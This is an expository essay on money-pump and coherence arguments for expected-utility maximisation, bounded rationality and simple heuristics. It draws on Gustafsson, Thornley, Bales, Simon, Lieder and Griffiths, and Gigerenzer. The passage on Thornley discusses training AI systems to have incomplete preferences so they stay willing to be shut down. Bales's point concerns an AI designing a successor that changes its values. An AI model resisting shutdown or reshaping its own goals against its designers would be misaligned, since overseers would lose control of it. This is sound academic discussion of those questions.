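A candidate who knows the dean's whole plan can avoid losing the $60. She can tell that she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her where she began, but poorer. She would rather keep the assistant professorship, so she refuses the second swap, having paid $20 for a job she prefers to the one she had.

Gustafsson therefore gives the dean a better plan. The dean announces three offers in advance. First, she can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and get no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for free, and if she refuses that, the assistant post for free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the last offer she would swap full for assistant. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. So refusing to pay now means becoming an associate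 professor, and she pays because she prefers being a full professor even with $20 less. She could have kept the same job for free by refusing all three offers. If small payments never change her mind, Gustafsson can lengthen the scheme until she pays over a million dollars.

A similar scheme works on people who make the Allais choices. Suppose someone prefers gamble D, with ten tickets worth $5 million, to gamble C, with 11 tickets worth $1 million, but would choose a certain million over a 10-in-11 chance of five million. She picks D. She then learns that the ticket drawn is one of the 11. The organiser offers to swap D for a certain million, and she accepts. If she foresees this, she knows that picking D means getting C, so she will pay a lawyer a dollar to bind her to D. Yet she could have had D for nothing by refusing the swap. So sticking to the Allais choices costs her money unless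 she can make a plan and keep to it.

### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that the first premise is false if it is meant to report a theorem, because none of the theorems that people cite for the premise proves it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents that meet certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility | It has nothing to do with losses |
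| Dutch book theorems | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

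The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument, but it assumes two of the axioms that the argument is meant to establish. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they rely on assumptions about how an agent would reason through a series of offers, and those assumptions may be false.

Completeness matters most here because an agent with incomplete preferences isn't an expected-utility maximiser, and Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume complete preferences. Gustafsson had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences.

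### The house and the flat

Suppose a woman owns a house by the sea and can't say whether she would prefer a flat near her sister. Having £500 more or less wouldn't settle the question. Call the house A, the flat B, and the house with £500 less in the bank A-minus. She prefers A to A-minus, but she can't rank B against either.

An estate agent offers to swap her house for the flat. She has no preference against it and agrees. Later he offers to swap them back for a fee of £500. She has no preference against that either. If she agrees again, she ends up with her original house and £500 less (A-minus), when she could have kept both the house and the money (A).

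In the dean's second scheme, the candidate's preferences require her to pay. Here the woman only might lose the £500, since her preferences also allow her to keep the flat. Thornley proposes that she never take anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the house, this rule excludes the house minus £500, so she keeps the flat. Her preferences remain incomplete, because she still can't rank the house and the flat.

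Thornley proves that the rule will never make her act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she thinks ahead. Suppose she turned down X earlier and must now choose between Y and Z, and she prefers Y. The rule makes her act against that preference only if it excludes Y, which it does only if she prefers X to Y. By transitivity, she then also prefers X to Z. Both remaining options are worse than X, so if she had thought ahead, she would not have turned X down. The proof works the same way for longer series of choices.

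Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) reach a compatible result by a different argument in *Small amendment arguments*. They find that cases like the choice between medicine and music, which a small raise fails to settle, need not create difficulty for rational choice, and that such cases arguably do so only if the preferences are complete after all.

Thornley also has a practical interest in the question, because he thinks that training AI systems to have incomplete preferences may keep them willing to be shut down. Researchers had neglected this idea because they believed such systems would be easy to exploit. He grants that AI systems trained in the ordinary way might still become maximisers for some other reason, and that non-maximisers can be dangerous too.

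### The replies

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted most of this but denied that anyone had made a serious mistake. He argued that a theorem always loses some of its assumptions when put into everyday English, and that nobody should read the popular versions as complete statements. Shah also offered a small theorem: if an agent can always name the sum it would pay to move from one state of the world to another, and no one can pump it for money, then its preferences don't run in a circle. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it falls well short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility, and an agent that can always name a sum already has complete preferences.

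Shah and Thornley eventually agreed on the mathematical result that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or risk being dominated. Shah thinks it is harmless to omit the condition on preferences, but Thornley thinks that condition assumes much of what the argument was meant to prove. Thornley's position is stronger, because a reader who takes the first premise literally will believe that incomplete preferences put an agent at a disadvantage, and no theorem on the list shows that they do.

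Yudkowsky was less conciliatory. He replied that if an agent can't compare two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps to money-pump it, and the agent won't object. He also challenged Thornley to name something that can steer the future powerfully, is not dominated, and still doesn't look like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley's rule answers the first point, since an agent that follows it will object to the second swap. The challenge is harder to meet, because nobody has yet built anything that settles it.

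Another critic pointed out that the woman can still lose £500 needlessly when chance is involved. Suppose a coin decides what she may choose from. On heads she can have the house minus £500, or the flat. On tails she can have the house, or the flat minus £500. Her preferences allow her to take the house minus £500 on heads and the flat minus £500 on tails. But taking the flat on heads and the house on tails would give her the same even chance of each home and save her £500 either way. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because she hasn't turned anything down before the toss.

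Thornley replies that chance can leave any agent with something worse than a different choice would have brought. That is true, but an expected-utility maximiser would never make this pair of choices, because choosing the house minus £500 over the flat means valuing the house more, and choosing the flat minus £500 over the house means the opposite. The woman can still protect herself by settling on a plan before the toss and sticking to it. While she follows the plan, she behaves much as someone with complete preferences would, though she need not have an opinion about any other pair of homes.

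### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the simple swap from A to B to A-minus forces nobody to lose, and *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a longer scheme that is meant to. In terms of the house and the flat, the woman hears in advance that she will get up to four offers, and that accepting any one of them ends the matter:

1. Keep the house and pay £500.
2. Keep the house and pay £1,000.
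3. Swap the house for the flat.
4. Swap the house for the flat and pay £500.

If she refuses them all, she keeps the house for nothing. Gustafsson assumes that she is cautious, meaning that she avoids any path that might leave her worse off than the alternative and can't leave her better off. Again she reasons backwards. She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks getting the flat minus £500 and can't get her anything she prefers to the flat. She would therefore accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between the house minus £1,000 and the flat, and she might choose either. So refusing the first offer risks getting the house minus £1,000 and can't get her anything she prefers to the house minus £500. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays £500 to keep her own house.

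The obvious response is that nobody made her do it. She could decide to refuse all four offers, or to take the flat at the third, without going against any of her preferences. She pays only because she treats her later choices as events she can't control, when they are up to her.

Gustafsson's answer assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open. Once the woman has given up the house, her having had it is a sunk cost, and it shouldn't count against taking A-minus now, as it does under Thornley's rule. If Gustafsson is right, the rule is irrational, and so is the person who keeps to D in the Allais case by refusing the swap. If he is wrong, his money pump for completeness fails, along with several others. His argument for completeness uses ten principles, but his case against Thornley relies mostly on this one.

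Thornley doesn't need to win that dispute when the question is how AI systems will behave. Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is about what capable systems will be like. A system can follow a rule that refers to its past choices, whether or not the rule is rational, if it keeps a record of what it has turned down. An AI system that avoided losing money this way would be under no pressure from such losses to complete its preferences.

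### How much does exploitation cost?

In work on whether AI will avoid exploitation, the philosopher Adam Bales finds fault with every step of the coherence argument and then asks what can still be defended.

Bales begins with continuity, the axiom that rules out absolute priorities. No one has found a true money pump against agents that violate it. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. Each penny removes some risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. An AI that assigned infinite badness to the suffering of infinitely many people would behave this way, and Bales sees no reason to expect all capable systems to avoid doing so.

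His main doubts concern the second premise. A hole in an agent's preferences costs it nothing until somebody knows about the hole, wants to profit from it and has the right goods to trade. Closing it also leaves the agent open to the more common kinds of exploitation. Fraudsters lie to their victims, investors profit from knowing more than the other side, and powerful countries make threats. All of these work perfectly well on someone with impeccable preferences. Effort spent on making preferences consistent is effort not spent on, say, understanding the stock market. (Consistency also takes computation, which can be very expensive.)

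Bales points to company boards as a rough test. Three directors voting on three plans can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, even if every director's own preferences are consistent. Boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, so presumably these cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it. This is suggestive at best, since a board isn't a single mind, and a rival can't easily offer it the series of trades that would exploit the cycle.

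Bales adds that even if capable systems did maximise expected utility, the triviality problem would remain, so we could not make useful predictions without some independent idea of what the systems want.

A weaker argument survives. Pressure to make AI systems competent will probably make their preferences somewhat more consistent, especially where exploitation is a real danger, such as when they often deal with people who want their money. That would bring them closer to expected-utility maximisers than they would otherwise be, but perhaps not very close. Bales suggests that forecasters use expected utility as one model among several, alongside game theory and looser ideas of what it means to pursue a goal.

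### Tversky's gambles

Circular preferences are easy to produce in the laboratory. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked students at Harvard to choose between pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as the black part of a circle, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. When choosing between neighbours, many students ignored the tiny difference in the circles and took the larger prize. They chose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But when choosing between a and e, they could see that e was much more likely to win and took it, so their preferences formed a cycle.

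Gustafsson gives a more everyday example. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, so for her health she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

Tversky had chosen these eight students from eighteen because their answers in a first session leaned this way. The experiment therefore shows that circular preferences exist and can last for weeks, but not that most people have them. No utility function over the gambles in the table fits the choices of people who do, so the descriptive claim is false of them unless we redescribe the gambles until one fits. Utility functions may fit simpler animals better than they fit people. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because an animal that notices fewer features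 of its options has fewer ways to be inconsistent.

These choices don't refute the axioms as a norm, because people can break a rule they ought to follow. When Tversky interviewed the students afterwards, none had noticed that their preferences were circular, and some emphatically denied that they could have chosen that way. People who are embarrassed to have broken a rule usually accept the rule. Whether they are right to accept it depends on arguments like Gustafsson's. Those arguments are strongest against circular preferences, because a money-pump argument against them needs fewer contestable assumptions than one for completeness.

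### Which way to coherence?

The candidate who lost $60 to the dean has no obvious reason, from her own point of view, to change her preferences, though it seems obvious to us that she should. Every swap gave her a job she preferred to the one she had, at a price she was glad to pay. To call the whole series a loss, we have to rank her preference for keeping the $60 above the three preferences that led her to spend it, and she has no such ranking.

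If she decides to reform, she has to reverse at least one of the three preferences, and the one she picks determines where she ends up.

| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| Assistant over full | Full, associate, assistant |
| Full over associate | Associate, assistant, full |
| Associate over assistant | Assistant, full, associate |

Any of the three reforms makes her safe from the dean, but each gives her a different favourite job, and the money pump gives her no reason to choose one reform over another. Each reform also looks like a mistake by her present preferences. Bales makes this point about an AI system with circular preferences that designs its own successor. A consistent successor would spend resources to get something the present system considers a change for the worse.

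Inconsistent valuations can undermine the standard an agent would use to judge changes to itself. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, can trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without minding either trade. Similar trades with other goods can take her to almost any position. If she is in effect indifferent between all these positions, she has no more reason to become consistent than to become less so.

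Shah had argued that coherence alone gives no reason to expect goal-directed AI, meaning AI that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the coherence arguments do imply a force towards such behaviour. The force is most plausible when an agent needs money or some other resource for nearly everything else it wants to do, because each time it trades in a loop it loses some of what it will need later. The force can also come from outside the agent, whatever the agent prefers. Agents that keep losing resources have less influence over what happens next, and engineers discard systems that waste money.

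But this force works only against losses that actually occur, and it stops when the losses stop. The candidate could end her losses by ranking the three jobs or by never going to see the dean again.

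## What becomes of maximisation when time and computation are limited?

The job candidate could see through the dean's scheme by reasoning backwards because the dean made only three offers. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), estimated that in the middle of a chess game the next sixteen moves can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. When he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than for the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

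Simon complained that economists' idea of rational choice makes impossible demands. A chooser must know every option, put a value on every outcome and usually attach a probability to each one. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these calculations when a choice is at all complicated. People tend to look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, a threshold psychologists call the aspiration level. A year later Simon named this strategy satisficing.

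### Selling a house

Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Buyers don't usually arrive together, so the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before he hears the next. He therefore needs a price at which to say yes, and this can make it reasonable to treat $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though anyone would rather have $25,000.

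With enough information he can calculate the best one. Suppose he gets one offer a week, equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and has to sell by the third week.

- In week three he takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average.
- In week two he should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Half the time he sells for $16,000 or $18,000, and half the time he waits for an average of $15,000, so he can expect $16,000.
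- In week one he should therefore refuse anything below $16,000.

Simon proved that, in general, the best acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and setting all his later prices as well as possible. But to use this rule, the seller needs almost complete information about the offers he will get in every future week, and few sellers have it.

Simon's seller uses a cruder method. Suppose he starts by holding out for $20,000. After offers of $13,000 and $14,500, he lowers his price to $17,000. He then refuses $15,500, lowers his price to $16,000, and sells for $16,200. If the early offers had all been close to $20,000, he would have raised his price. In general, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A more persistent seller might keep his price and look for buyers in the next town. Simon's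 seller never calculates a probability or finds out what he would have got by waiting another week.

At a fixed aspiration level, we can still describe this seller as maximising a utility function that gives 1 to every satisfactory price and 0 to the rest, which is how Simon wrote the model. But this function gives $16,000 and $25,000 the same value, although the seller cares about the difference, and it changes every time he lowers his price.

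Satisficing also works without a complete ranking. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a warmer climate is worth. The woman who couldn't rank medicine against music could choose a career this way and leave her preferences incomplete.

### Deciding how long to think

An economist might answer that a quick choice can be the best one once we count the costs of search and thought. Simon agreed that if the seller could measure these costs, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but he objected that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs".

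*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a regress that arises when an agent tries to account for the computation its decisions require. The agent wants the policy with the highest utility, U, but evaluating policies takes a lot of computation. So it subtracts a penalty for that computation, C, and looks for the policy with the highest U − C. But maximising U − C also takes computation, so the agent ought to subtract a further penalty, C′, and so on forever.

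Each new problem is also usually harder than the last. A shopper who wants to know whether another ten phone contracts are worth reading has to estimate what is in them, which might be harder than reading them.

Satisficing avoids this regress because the seller needs only an acceptable price, not an estimate of what further search would bring. Researchers who want to keep maximisation have instead avoided the regress by letting someone or something other than the agent do the maximising.

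### The best program for the machine

A chess program that always finds the right move is no use if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore propose that designers stop asking which action is best and ask which program is best for the machine they have. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the environments the machine will face:

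l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here V is the expected utility that program l achieves on machine M in the set of environments E, and "argmax" means the program for which V is largest. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. That number is huge but finite, so at least one program must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify it.

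Russell and Subramanian can answer this question for simpler machines. One of their examples is a mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, with the running times and qualities from their small illustration, and that a procedure produces nothing of value unless it finishes.

| Procedure | Seconds needed | Quality of the answer | Average value if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds |
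|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

If the next letter always takes exactly 8 seconds to arrive, the best program runs the slow procedure. If the arrival time is random, the slow procedure finishes only 30% of the time, and the medium one does better. Running the fast procedure first and then the medium one also averages 0.25, and no other sequence beats that. The designer works out the best program before switching the machine on, so the sorter never has to calculate how long to spend on a letter.

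But suppose the designer installs the medium procedure and the letters then start arriving exactly every 8 seconds. An agent trying to maximise the quality of its answers would switch to the slow procedure. The sorter carries on with the medium one, because nothing in it represents quality or arrival times. Russell and Subramanian accept this. In their account, the utility function defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain a copy of it.

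Bounded optimality needs a further condition before it can define intelligence, because a machine that can run only one program is bounded-optimal whatever that program does. Russell and Subramanian suggest that AI is the study of bounded optimality, particularly for complex environments and reasonably powerful computers, which excludes such cases. They expect the strict standard to be hard to reach for complicated agents. A program meets their looser standard if it would do at least as well in difficult environments on a machine faster by some constant factor as any rival does on the original machine.

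### The price of a better guess

People have limited hardware too. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue that, given what a human brain can do, a person should use the heuristic, or rule of thumb, with the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and mental effort it is expected to take. They avoid the regress as Russell and Subramanian do, except that evolution, childhood development and learning replace the designer. These processes have already found the heuristics for most of the decisions people face, so people don't have to work out which one is best themselves.

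This approach makes some apparent mistakes look like a sensible use of limited time. In the 1970s Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were too close to the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial guess, the anchor, and adjust it too little. But if each adjustment takes time and brings a smaller improvement than the last, it makes sense to stop early. People should then adjust less when their time is more valuable and more when errors have worse consequences.

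Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with 30 people online, six of whom they excluded for misunderstanding the task. Participants saw a bus timetable and ten past departure times, and predicted when someone who had just reached the stop would get on a bus. They could score up to 100 points for each prediction. Everyone did the task under four conditions, which combined a penalty of either zero or 30 points per second of thinking with a penalty of either zero or 10 points per unit of error.

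Participants behaved as if they started from a delay of about seven and a half minutes and moved part of the way towards the true answer. The table shows what share of the distance they covered on average.

| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both effects were in the direction the theory predicts. Charging for time cut the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. Nobody could have averaged 100%, because the delays were partly random. Lieder and colleagues had to infer the anchors from the answers in this experiment, but they found the same effects in a second one, where they supplied the anchors.

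These results are good evidence that anchoring is not a fixed defect, since people changed how much they adjusted when the incentives changed. They are weaker evidence that people adjust by the *optimal* amount, because almost any theory predicts that people will take more care when they lose points for mistakes and hurry when they lose points for taking time. However, Lieder and colleagues compared their model with rival accounts numerically and report that it performed better.

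### Ortega and Braun's formula

Both proposals so far need somebody to specify what the agent can compute and what each computation costs. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, replace these details with a single measure. Their agent has a default policy, p₀, which describes how likely it is to choose each option before it thinks. Thinking changes these probabilities to a new set, p, and the bigger the change, the more it costs. The agent's choices maximise

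Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence of p from the default, which is zero when the two are the same and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of thought, which is cheap when β is large. The probabilities that maximise the whole expression are

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

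Suppose an agent has two options, worth 1 and 0, and a default policy that picks each half the time. The equal defaults cancel out. At β = 1, the better option has a weight of e¹, or about 2.72, and the worse one e⁰, or 1. The agent therefore chooses the better option with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. At β = 4, the weights are 54.6 and 1, and the probability is 98%. We can check that these probabilities are the best ones by calculating the whole expression for several policies.

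| Chance of choosing the better option | Divergence from the default | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 73% | 0.111 | **0.620** | 0.703 |
| 98% | 0.603 | 0.379 | **0.831** |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.827 |

When thinking takes too much time or computation, always choosing the better option is worse than tossing a coin. At β = 0 the agent sticks to its default, and as β grows without limit it becomes an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) points out that the formula reduces to the logit rule, a standard model of noisy choice, when the default gives every option the same probability.

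The agent in this formula maximises a single quantity other than expected reward. Its best plan is to choose at random among options, which does better than always choosing any one of them, as it did for the animal that limited its risk of death. Here, randomising is better because the formula penalises certainty about which option to choose.

Ortega and Braun's unusual answer to the regress is that the agent must not be able to reason about its limits at all. It searches at random until its resources run out, and the trade-off exists only in an observer's description of the results. Their example is an agent that draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back and remembers the highest number so far. If half the balls are marked 1 and half 0, the agent has a 75% chance of seeing a 1 within two draws and a 98% chance within six. An observer can fit the formula to these results with β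 at about 1.1 for two draws and 4.1 for six, but the agent doesn't use the formula.

The formula is general because it leaves out how the agent computes anything, and this is also its main weakness. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that researchers often treat the divergence as a generic proxy for the resources used to process information. It can be a poor proxy. For someone evenly divided between yes and no, the divergence between that default and the right answer is the same for "Is 91 a prime number?" as for "Can White force a win from the opening position in chess?" Yet dividing 91 by 7 settles the first question, while no computer can settle the second. The formula can allow for this difference only if each question has its own β, which has to come from outside the formula. Ortega and Braun leave it to future work to connect their formula with the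 time and memory that computer scientists measure.

### Is this still maximisation?

Supporters of maximisation can fairly say that a limited agent may still be a maximiser. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best possible strategy for some problems in which information is costly. Simon didn't think satisficing and maximising were opposed. He allowed that people might adjust their aspiration levels rationally, and that comparing two decision procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

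Someone who is free to choose the costs can make any behaviour optimal. If an agent takes the worse of our two options 90% of the time, its behaviour is optimal under Ortega and Braun's formula with β = 1 and a default policy that picks the better option 4% of the time. This is the triviality problem again, with costs and defaults to adjust as well as rewards. Ortega and colleagues concede the general point in a footnote.

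Lieder and Griffiths's method is open to a similar complaint. Researchers define the problem a person faces, make assumptions about the mind's operations and how much time and computation they take, derive the best heuristic and test it against data. If the predictions are wrong, they revise the problem or the assumptions and try again, so a determined theorist could keep revising until the person's behaviour counted as rational.

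There are two reasons to think this doesn't make the approach empty. One is that its users sometimes conclude that people fall short of the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths report that people's planning in one set of tasks achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In some tests of perception, people collect more information than they should before deciding. The researchers reported these gaps instead of inventing penalties to explain them away.

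The approach has also predicted something new, which an explanation made up afterwards couldn't do. Lieder and his collaborators had a computer search for the best heuristics for choosing between gambles when looking up each payoff has a cost. It found one that psychologists hadn't described, for cases where the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. The chooser looks only at what each gamble pays if the likeliest outcome occurs, and takes the first gamble whose payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule in the kind of problem for which it is optimal.

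So the descriptive claim, that observers can describe intelligent behaviour as maximisation, has some content when researchers set the costs themselves or measure them independently, but very little when they infer the costs from the behaviour they want to explain. Lieder and Griffiths call their own approach a methodological device, not a complete theory of how people think.

This is weaker evidence than it might seem for the predictive claim that capable agents tend to become maximisers. If evolution or a designer has done the maximising, the agent may, like the mail sorter, have only the resulting habits. The people at the bus stop were more flexible than the sorter because they changed their behaviour within one session when the prices changed. But a simple rule such as "hurry when the points are falling" might produce much of that effect without anyone comparing costs with benefits.

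Whether the best program for a machine is itself a maximiser depends partly on how varied the machine's work is. Lieder and Griffiths point out that having a separate heuristic for every situation would take too many resources, not least because the agent would have to choose between them. An agent that often meets new situations may therefore do better to work out the consequences of its actions, at least when it has time, whereas a machine that reads addresses all day does not need to.

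## When do simple rules do better than optimisation?

The mail sorter uses a crude procedure because it has no time for a better one. But the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that some simple rules give more accurate answers than elaborate calculation, even when time and computing power are unlimited.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, begin with a man who arrives at a hospital with a heart attack. To decide whether he is at high risk, the doctor could combine all her measurements or ask at most three questions. If his systolic blood pressure is below 91, he is at high risk. If it isn't and he is under 62.5 years old, he is at low risk. If he is older, his risk is high only if his heart is beating too fast. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues found that these questions classified patients more accurately than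 some complex statistical methods.

Todd and Gigerenzer call a rule ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of its environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of a baseball player running to catch a high ball. If he keeps his eyes on the ball and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, he will reach the place where it comes down without calculating the effect of wind or spin. The rule fails if he applies it when the ball has only just left the bat.

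### Which city is larger?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a rule called take-the-best on questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know the populations has to guess from other facts about the cities, which psychologists call cues. The rule has four steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
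2. If you have heard of both, consider the cue with the highest validity. To find a cue's validity, take all the pairs in which one city has the feature and the other doesn't, and count how often the city with the feature is larger. For a football team in the top division, the figure is 87%.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

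For Hamburg and Cologne, the search ends at the fifth cue.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Exposition site | 91% | yes | yes |
| Top-division football team | 87% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity railway | 78% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 77% | **yes** | **no** |

The rule correctly chooses Hamburg without using the four remaining cues, such as whether the city has a university. It gets Nuremberg and Duisburg wrong. Nuremberg had been an exposition site and Duisburg hadn't, so the rule stops at the second cue and chooses Nuremberg regardless of the later ones, although Duisburg had about 42,000 more people.

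### Twenty environments

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the data and adds up the results. They used 20 data sets on subjects including house prices, school dropout rates and how long mammals sleep. They also tested tallying, which counts the cues on each side, weighting them equally, and Minimalist, which is take-the-best with the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages.

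| Method | Cues used, out of 7.7 | Correct on cases it had learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression best matched the cases used to fit it, but take-the-best predicted new cases most accurately. Its lead was only three percentage points, but Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result, nobody expected take-the-best to win.

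Putting the cues in random order lowered the rule's accuracy by six points, so knowing which cues to try first accounts for much of that accuracy. Take-the-best needs little information to answer a question, but learning the order takes a good deal more, because the learner has to check every cue against past cases.

The amount of training data also matters. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city question against a neural network and other complex methods, which did better than take-the-best once they had trained on more than about 40% of the cities. Brighton later objected that the test had included the training cities, which favours memorising. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size. On the house prices, however, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) found in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that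 take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons and lost to it after 100.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain results like these by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no method can predict.

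Suppose a café sells 42 coffees on half of all Tuesdays and 62 on the other half, so the average is 52. The new manager doesn't know this. She could forecast 50 every week because it is a round number, or she could average the sales on past Tuesdays.

| Forecast | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 104 |
| Average of 2 past Tuesdays | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
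| Average of 25 past Tuesdays | 0 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| Average of 100 past Tuesdays | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The round number is always wrong by 2. The average of two Tuesdays has no bias, but half the time it is 42 or 62, which is wrong by 10. The manager needs to average 25 Tuesdays to do as well as the fixed forecast. But in a café that sells 72 coffees on an average Tuesday, the bias² of "always 50" would be 484, and copying last Tuesday's sales would do much better. The fixed forecast is therefore ecologically rational only in the first café.

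Regression can adapt to almost any set of cues, so with few data it also fits chance patterns in the sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with curves fitted to 30 days of London temperatures. More flexible curves fitted those 30 days more closely, but a fairly simple curve made the best predictions for other days.

Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring how the cues overlap. If cities with football teams also tend to have universities, the two cues carry some of the same information. Regression estimates this overlap, and with few data the estimate is often wrong. When researchers modified take-the-best to allow for overlap, its accuracy on new cities fell to about the level of the complex methods. But ignoring overlap doesn't always help. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments, and the modified rule did worse than the original in one and better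 in the other. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both.

Ignoring the later cues doesn't change the answer if their importance falls off fast enough. Suppose the cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first outweighs the other three together, so take-the-best gives the same answer as adding up all the weights. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together outweigh the first, so take-the-best can give the wrong answer.

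### Dividing money equally

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the best way to divide money among investments, given their average returns, how much those returns vary and how closely they move together. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that he invested for his own retirement by dividing his money equally instead of using this method.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. The models included Markowitz's and several designed to cope with errors in the estimates. None was consistently better than equal division on any of three measures: return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

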